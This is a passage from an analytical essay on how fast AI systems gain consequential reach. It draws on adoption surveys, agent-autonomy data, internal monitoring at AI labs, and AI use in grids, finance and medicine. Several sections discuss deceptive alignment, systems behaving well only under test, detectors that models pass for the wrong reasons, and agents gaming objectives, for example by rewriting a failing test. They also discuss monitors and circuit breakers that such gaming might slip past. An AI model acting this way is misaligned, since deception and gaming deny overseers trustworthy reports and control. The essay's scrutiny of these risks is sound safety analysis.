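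Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of the failure is also doubtful. They say such errors are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs, but the first version was a penalised logistic regression, a relative of the simple methods they found in cautious fields. In 2022 Epic released a more complex version that combines many decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version ranked patients correctly 65 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the system, and the new one 82 to 92 percent. The new version's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. Still, at a setting that caught 60 percent of cases, 74 to 87 percent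 of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, before anyone had published an external validation across several centres. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, four years after the critical study.

Part of this history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Outside researchers found the fault, Epic rebuilt the model, and the new version works better. The damage was limited because the model could only raise alerts, and doctors still diagnosed patients themselves. The alerts may have helped in some places. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports from its own study that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts.

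But hospitals are among the more careful buyers of technology, and hundreds of them installed Epic's model even though it did little of what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems with badly specified objectives to be ineffective, and this one was, but hospitals still installed it because the fault was hard to see. A hospital would presumably demand more evidence before letting a model prescribe drugs, though we can't infer from the Epic case how much more.

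### When failures are hard to see or too large to repeat

Car crashes are much easier to notice than missed warnings. If a self-driving car hits someone, people know which company made it, and a regulator can revoke the company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations. Market forces arguably failed to align profits with the public good, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular feed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

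Proxy gaming makes harm even harder to trace. The company with the invoice agent would see its share of on-time payments rise. It might learn that the dates had been changed only when suppliers complained, and its auditors might then have to work out which of several systems had changed them. The car industry is therefore a favourable case for the argument, because failure there is public and quick. The evidence from it is also limited to four companies, and the outcome at Tesla is unresolved.

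Competition can lower safety standards before regulators step in. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this has been extremely common, citing steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. In each industry, companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others until regulation made the companies bear them. The history supports their claim that societies know how to stop competition from lowering standards. But the accidents generally came before the correction, as did Cruise's poor record on the road. Societies can learn this way when each accident is small enough to survive and study, but they could not count on doing so with a system that had world-scale reach, because its first serious failure might be too large to repair.

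Narayanan and Kapoor consider a case like this, in which a company is so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They reply that such a concentration of power is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they recommend decentralisation and resilience. That may be good policy, but in making this reply they concede that the market would not be enough to stop a dominant firm from giving a flawed system enormous reach.

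They also acknowledge that if a person has to review every action, either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or the organisation loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits, which preserve more of the benefits of automation. Firms under pressure may not keep those controls strict, and the example of social media is not encouraging.

### Where no gate stands

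The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group argues that they look at the most conservative users of AI, but that the most aggressive users will determine how fast it spreads.

In July 2025 the social media site X released an untested update to Grok, a chatbot already in use. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. An approval covers a system only as tested. Owners can later change the model, its instructions or its tools, and simulations by Pan and colleagues showed that a larger network with exactly the same controls can start gaming a proxy. To remain useful, gatekeeping would have to cover every important change.

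The episode doesn't refute the whole argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had already mentioned similar failures, such as Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers apparently hadn't expected. They noted that these applications were not highly consequential. Grok's update shows that a large company may skip testing for a chatbot, but not whether it would do the same for a system that controlled something dangerous.

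The AI Futures Project's second point is that people can use language models at work without asking their employers. A hospital that wanted a sepsis model in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the model to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan by typing it in. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its members, a doctor, finds the figure plausible. Lawyers and programmers have taken up chatbots in much the same way. The group thinks people can fit a language model into a job without reorganising anything because it is so general and works somewhat like a human assistant. On this account, the slow spread of the older prediction tools that Narayanan and Kapoor counted is weak evidence about language models.

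Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that how long people use a system, and for which tasks, matters more than how many can use it or have ever used it. Surveys of doctors' AI use include the transcription of dictated notes, and in one survey only about 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use reasonable, because an unreliable system can still help catch errors. They don't expect doctors to hand over their decisions, since malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage it.

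Both sides have a point, partly because they are describing different things. The AI Futures Project is right that much AI advice now reaches professionals without passing any institutional test, so organisations do not approve every system before it influences important decisions. But a chatbot that comments on a treatment plan has no power to prescribe, and in that role it influences treatment only through a doctor who can ignore it. Informal use is therefore better evidence that gatekeepers miss some uses of AI than that AI systems are gaining control.

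Advice can still matter a great deal when the person taking it is powerful. The AI Futures Project mentions press reports that the Trump administration's 2025 tariff rates may have come from a chatbot, because several popular models gave a similar formula when asked. The government denied it. If the reports were true, officials still chose to adopt the formula and could have reversed it, but an untested system would have shaped trade with most of the world through a staff member's browser, with no contract, pilot study or regulator involved.

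The AI Futures Project also argues that average adoption is the wrong measure, because its concern is adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are experts in AI, face little regulation and already use their latest models internally, so caution in hospitals does not slow them. If AI speeds up their research enough to produce superintelligence, the group expects the laboratories to use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable model would still need a licence to sell a drug. This reply does not address systems that can influence the people who issue licences, so the two sides' disagreement about machine persuasion is important. Narayanan and Kapoor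 predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit.

### Systems that behave well only under test

Staged testing is especially difficult if a system can tell that it is being tested. In deceptive alignment, a system appears to follow its designers' intentions until it has enough power to do otherwise. Such a system would pass every stage, and its good record would make it seem safe to trust with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They regard it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should address before release and throughout deployment.

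Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for confidence. Checks for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluations, and better AI helps to detect deception as well as to carry it out. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, which an employer cannot do with a job applicant, though they note that the value of this depends on investment in interpretability methods. These are real advantages, but a detector is still a test that a model can pass for the wrong reasons. If developers change a model until the detector stops reporting deception, they may have removed the deception or only the signs that the detector recognises. To tell the difference, they would need checks that they had not used in training.

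Besides testing, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to lie outside the model, where they will work whether the danger comes from a criminal or a misaligned system. Against AI-written phishing messages, for example, they recommend email filters, browser warnings and staff training over trying to build a model that never writes a misleading email. They apply the same reasoning to critical infrastructure and to laboratories that could make dangerous organisms. Such defences make the argument less dependent on premise 2, that gaming will show up early, because they can limit the harm from a system that should have failed its tests but passed.

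The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and thinks they could give people time to find better solutions. It doubts they would stop a much more capable system, and compares relying on them to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still investigate whether their own employees are loyal. The comparison is fair if the opponent is vastly superior to its guards, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be when people have AI tools of their own.

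Controls have to suit the threat. An email filter stops messages that the recipient's employer never approved, but a national food-purchasing agent that games its objective would be sending valid orders from an authorised account, so a defence against intruders would let them through. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and these could apply to authorised users too. A government could block any agent from committing more than a week's supply of grain in a day without a second signature. It would have to consider grain when choosing the thresholds, and keep the limit in place even after a year without problems.

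## How much work do organisations hand to AI systems without supervision?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will be slow to let AI make consequential decisions. People cite four kinds of figures for and against this: how many people or firms use AI, how much of their work involves it, how much autonomy they give it, and how consequential its tasks are. Only the last two bear directly on reach. If every manager at a grocery chain asks a chatbot to word staff notices, adoption is complete but the chatbot has almost no reach. If a rival chain lets one agent order stock for every shop without approval, that agent has considerable reach, even if only one employee uses it.

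### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work

For several years the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". The think tank EIG reports that, under that wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. The Federal Reserve (2026) put the share at about 18 percent by the end of the year. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new question. Joining the two series would therefore show adoption almost doubling when firms' use of AI had probably changed little.

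AI use has grown modestly under the new wording. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts use in early May at about 34 percent in finance and insurance and 14 percent in retail.

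These percentages count a corner shop and a national bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on more detailed Census questions from the same winter, also gives results weighted by employment. The 18 percent of firms that used AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. Most of them (57 percent) used it in three or fewer business functions. Few businesses respond to the survey, and those that do may use AI more or less than the rest. Only about one in ten answered an earlier set of supplementary questions, according to slides on the National Academies website.

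McKinsey, a consultancy, reports much higher figures, largely because it asks different people. It surveyed 1,719 people online in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). But 36 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and very few firms are that large.

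McKinsey also asked about agents, which it defines as AI systems that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and execute several steps of a workflow. At the billion-dollar organisations, 40 percent of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one function, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Across all respondents, 12 percent reported scaling agents in information technology, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. An organisation counted as scaling agents may have one that answers questions about holiday entitlement or a hundred that pay suppliers, with or without a person approving each payment.

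Surveys of workers give a better idea of how much work involves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay cited an estimate that generative AI, which produces material such as text and code, assisted 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share was 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, based on a nationally representative online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. In the same quarter, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. The share of work hours in the same series was 4.1 percent in late 2024, so it rose by about half in under two years. Comparing the 2026 figure with the essay's estimate would overstate the growth, because the series was already above the essay's range in late 2024.

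Bick, Blandin and Deming explain how they calculate these figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. Workers report how many days they used AI and choose a band, such as one to four hours, for the time they spent actively using it on those days. The bands give a lower and an upper bound, and the published figure is the midpoint. Results for particular groups fluctuate considerably. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, the share rose from 9.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 15.1 percent two quarters later.

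Counting only active use is reasonable for chatbots, but it is a serious limitation when measuring autonomy. If a worker spends five minutes instructing an agent that then runs alone for three hours, the survey would presumably record five minutes. A shift from chatbots to unsupervised agents could therefore leave the figure unchanged or lower it.

People seem to use AI less where errors have serious consequences. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on the same survey, which asked nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Standard predictions based on the content of the work suggest that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but 16.8 percent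 do. Use also falls short of predictions for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for compliance, tasks in which privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter a great deal.

This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor better than the older prediction tools they counted, because it concerns the general-purpose systems that their critics said would spread differently. It does not show that organisations keep AI out of important decisions. About 80 percent of chief executives use AI at work, but the survey does not record whether they use it for tasks such as drafting speeches or for decisions such as which factories to close.

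### How much autonomy people allow

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring supervision. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. A fifth said that AI did most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Usually, though, AI did only part of a task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 10 percent said AI did most or all of that work, compared with less than 7 percent for each of the other nine tasks.

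Workers used 66 percent of AI outputs with no more than minor edits, but they left only 6 percent unchanged, so they had usually looked at the output long enough to alter it. Light editing could mean that the work was good or that the reader was in a hurry.

AI developers can observe agents more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and software that other companies build on its Claude models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

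These minutes measure running time, which is different from the difficulty of the task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but the model might finish them much faster. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, but still concludes that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle, partly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. If that is right, the reach people grant AI systems could grow quickly without any advance in AI, because users change their settings.

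Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but many users change this setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

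That interpretation is plausible, but people who complete 750 sessions within a few months may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions also help only if the user can see that something is wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections. If an agent gamed its objective by rewriting a failing test to make it pass, the user would see a passing test and have little reason to interrupt.

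Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) from software that other companies build. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic found few groups of actions that combined high risk with high autonomy, and it believes many of the riskiest were tests.

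These figures are reassuring about the typical action but less informative about the most harmful ones. The 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions in the sample, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is rarely disastrous. A reversible action can be worse if nobody reverses it in time, as with the national food purchaser's orders. People were also less involved in difficult work, taking some part in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic could not see whether anybody reviewed the results later, or whether an apparent financial trade was real.

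*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 prominent agents from a wider range of developers. It used Feng, McDonald and Zhang's earlier scale of user roles, which runs from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants generally operated at levels 1 to 3. The five agents that control a web browser operated at levels 4 and 5, and two of them gave users no way to take part once the agent had started. Businesses set up their own agents at levels 1 or 2, with a person making most of the choices. Once deployed, these agents often operated at levels 3 to 5, with an event such as a new email starting a task that nobody supervised. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, although those four run autonomously.

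Staufer and colleagues relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents' behaviour. The index therefore describes what the products allow, which may be more than customers use. It also cannot show how autonomous AI products are on average, because it includes only products with at least level 2 autonomy. A highly autonomous product can still have limited reach. For example, the agents in HubSpot's Breeze can operate at level 5 when changes in data trigger them, but they act mainly on the customer's own databases and internal tools.

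According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Evaluating the underlying model is not enough, because the tools and permissions a developer adds can change what the model does. Buyers who want to test an agent before giving it access may therefore have to do much of the testing themselves.

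### Inside the companies that build AI

AI developers are the extreme case because, as the AI Futures Project argued, the caution that slows hospitals does not slow them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. By comparison, Claude Code accounts for 4.5 percent of public commits, or recorded code changes, on the software-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure understates AI's share of public code because it leaves out other companies' AI tools.

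The 80 percent figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how much went unsupervised. Engineers still direct and review Claude's work, but Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already provides an extra check on proposed changes. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

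Narayanan regards programming as evidence for his view. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, he accepts that AI now writes most code, but argues that writing it is only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes checking the code, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility for the result. He says these parts have grown as AI has taken over the writing. Mounk asks whether this might only reflect the present stage of the technology, since a company designed around AI could leave people much less of the deciding and checking.

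Anthropic's figures suggest that the company is handing more of its AI research to Claude, under human supervision. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains would mean an AI system identifying a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without human involvement. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

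At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 cases to people. Employees see far more than those 50 because they also supervise agents in their own work. But they could not read everything that 30,000 agents do, and the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many others the monitor should have blocked. If agents game their objectives in ways that the monitors don't detect, the company may not find out.

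In *Research acceleration*, a post from early September 2026 about its efforts to automate research, OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of work, while OpenAI's claim is about an ability, so comparing them does not show which company has automated more. Both companies sell the systems they describe, so they have a reason to make them look capable. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its main figures.

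### Why the average can be low

These figures suggest that organisations in most of the economy are giving AI systems reach slowly. Many workers use AI, but only for a small part of their time, and they usually do some of each task themselves. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. This is consistent with the national figures, because one company hardly affects a national average. If a company with 5,000 employees handed all its work to AI agents, that would affect about 0.003 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States, too few for a national survey to detect.

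The company could still matter a great deal, because an average counts every hour equally, and an hour spent changing a model that thousands of businesses use can affect far more people than an hour spent writing advertisements. The same would be true of an agent at a grid operator or in a government purchasing office. But agents at AI companies may not have great reach yet. A coding agent may work for hours with access only to a test system, and a person may still decide whether to release what it produces.

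To measure directly how much reach organisations grant AI agents, researchers would have to ask them how much an agent may spend without a second signature, which equipment or records it may change, and how long it would take someone to reverse its actions. Neither the Census Bureau nor McKinsey reports any of this. Firms that could not answer would be of particular interest, because a firm that had deployed an agent properly would know.

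## How far are AI systems inside power grids, finance, medicine and armed forces?

Regulators and operators have published some of the information about power grids, finance, medicine and armed forces that business surveys leave out. Their documents give a fair idea of what AI recommends, decides or physically controls, who must approve it, and whether anyone could intervene in time.

All four sectors automated some of their work long before language models existed. A relay that disconnects a faulty power line acts faster than any person could, but it follows a rule an engineer wrote. Narrow machine learning, in which a program learns a single task from data (such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand), has also been routine for years. General-purpose agents are much newer, so a grid's decades of largely automatic operation are not evidence that anyone has put such an agent in control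 of it.

### Power grids and nuclear plants

Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand. Machine learning mostly helps the people in the control room. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give its staff recommendations during critical moments.

Operational technology is the computers that run physical equipment, such as turbines and dam gates. The main official advice on using AI there is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. The document sorts uses of AI by their closeness to the equipment. In the layers that run a plant, AI usually means narrow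 predictive models. Some controllers beside the machinery use small pre-trained models to balance loads or keep a process in a safe state, so machine learning does control some physical equipment. Further from the machinery, models look for signs of a failing part and recommend maintenance. Language models typically work in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment. They advise owners to limit AI's active control when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where a model needs plant data, they prefer that the plant send the data out without giving the model a standing connection back in. A model that receives data this way can still give bad advice, but it has no way to open a valve.

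CISA can't penalise an owner who ignores this advice. Owners may not know they have AI to limit, because suppliers now build it into control devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose such features and let the operator turn them off. It also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, so a plant might have a manual override that its staff can't use well.

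General-purpose agents now help plan grid operations. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator in which language models help check requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that agents now do this in daily operation. Each night they examine more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Another agent watches critical outages continuously and alerts staff to new concerns. None of the agents Khuhro describes switches equipment, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the agents, so his favourable account of the results needs independent confirmation.

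The reviewers have time to step in because the work they are checking has not yet begun, but they may not notice a mistake. Checking the requests takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages, and the agents are meant partly to reduce that time. If an agent passes a dangerous request as routine, a reviewer who now concentrates on the flagged ones may approve it too. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the developers, who expect eventually to have hundreds of agents, test each one separately to catch invented results and plan to test them together later.

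Bad information in a control room can do great damage even if the software that supplies it controls nothing. In August 2003 a fault stopped the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realise that warnings had stopped. Several lines failed, the disturbance spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, according to the two governments' joint investigation. The alarm software contained no AI. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a national laboratory's language-model tool for making sense of such alarms. It might have helped in 2003, but a similar tool that left out an important alarm could mislead operators who had come to depend on its summaries.

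No US regulator has to approve a grid operator's advisory software before it goes into use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory standards and audits utilities against them. One requires utilities to record how important systems are configured and to authorise changes to that configuration. According to *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, a supplier's update to a model can change how a tool behaves without altering anything in that record. The utility's change process may then fail to detect the update.

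T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that more than 25 organisations, including NERC and several grid operators, have joined a project to develop a common way of assessing AI before operational use. They plan to classify uses by risk and by level of autonomy. The project is voluntary, and its members include Microsoft and Nvidia, which have a commercial interest in the outcome.

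The new binding rules of 2026 mostly concern how much electricity AI uses. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes a federal order of July 2026 that gave NERC until the end of the year to propose standards for data centres and similar loads. Such loads can change their demand within seconds, and NERC's chief executive pointed to events in Virginia and Texas where they amplified instability on the grid. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, submitted separate proposals in November. A data centre could therefore disturb a grid even though no model inside it has access to grid controls. This danger is real but unrelated to the models' objectives.

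The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, document its accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. The organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it. For critical infrastructure, suppliers generally assess their own compliance, without prior approval from an outside body. An agent that only reviews maintenance requests might not count as a safety component.

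These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Act as one of the limits that slow AI down in consequential work. They also mention credible concerns that such rules are too onerous. Because the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply, they can explain caution on European grids so far only if operators acted in anticipation of them.

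Nuclear plants face much stricter control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors, and a plant must get its approval before making changes that could significantly affect safety. In 2024 the NRC finished checking its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides against possible uses of AI. It found the framework generally sufficient, though some guidance could be clearer. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of guides that explain how to keep the air in a control room breathable and the radiation low during an accident. If AI ran the plant with nobody in the room, the guidance might need to concentrate on protecting the equipment.

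Much of the NRC's own use of AI is modest. For example, it uses language processing to classify reports of past events, while experts keep the final judgement. The agency now calls even this "super intelligence" on its website. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that an executive order of September 2026 led the agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" throughout its communications, so the new name doesn't mean that reactors have more capable software.

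Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the NRC has also considered more specific rules, but the agency may have fewer people to write and enforce them. In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, Stephen Saunders notes that the Trump administration described the agency as overly risk-averse and proposed cutting its 2027 budget by about 8 percent and removing nearly 200 posts. He sees this as a deliberate weakening of the regulator. The administration says its aim is to build reactors faster, partly to power AI.

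### Finance

Financial firms have long let software place orders in fractions of a second without a person approving each trade. The best-known failure occurred on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two US market regulators reconstructed this Flash Crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Volume was a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. But fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only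 about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, before recovering most of the loss. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, which left few buyers for some shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

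Others dispute how much of the crash to blame on the selling program. The futures exchange argued that the firm's orders were a small part of total volume, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with using deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. The program followed its users' instructions exactly and had no way to search for other means of raising a score, so the proxy was bad, but the program did not game it. The crash still shows how a proxy can fail because other programs react to it.

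The fall in the futures market stopped after an automatic control halted trading for five seconds. The wider market didn't fall far enough to trigger its circuit breakers, which halt all trading. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares, and since 2013 rules have kept each share's trades within a band around its recent average price. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 now normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers another halt, and a fall of 20 percent stops trading for the rest of the day. The market-wide breakers took effect four times in March 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor see such controls as an example of how societies regulate a dangerous new use once it appears.

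Circuit breakers can make trading harder. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, and investors struggled to price funds when some of the funds' holdings had stopped trading. The breakers also protect the market better than they protect a firm from its own software. In August 2012 the trading company Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers and left an obsolete program active on the eighth. Staff misunderstood the fault and made it worse by removing the new code from the other seven, which activated the old program there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

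Financial firms mostly approve their own AI systems. US brokers must check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange, and European firms must test trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once. No regulator examines each new model before a bank uses it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 75 percent were already using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. General-purpose foundation models accounted for 17 percent of uses. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it.

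The 2 percent is a share of uses, so it doesn't measure how much money the autonomous systems control. It may also leave out older trading software that firms don't call AI. In 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that more capable trading models might learn that market stress creates chances for profit and then act to make stress more likely. This would be proxy gaming with serious consequences, since a firm's profit would rise as the market it depends on became less stable. The committee had no example of a model doing this.

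The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the largest economies, worries more about many firms depending on the same few suppliers of models, chips and cloud computing. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked comparable data. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests based on AI failures. Until authorities run such tests, nobody will know whether controls designed for faster versions of familiar trading would also stop agents that follow similar advice across many markets.

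### Medicine

A company usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States, including software that diagnoses or treats patients. The FDA's list of authorised devices that use AI passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and about three-quarters were for radiology. A typical device marks a suspected stroke on a scan and moves the patient up a doctor's list. Each authorisation covers a stated use, so a company can't sell software authorised for stroke detection as a tool for general diagnosis.

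A few medical devices operate with more autonomy. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for damage to the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and 90 percent of those without it. It can only refer a patient to a specialist or recommend another test in a year, and either result leaves time for a person to correct a mistake.

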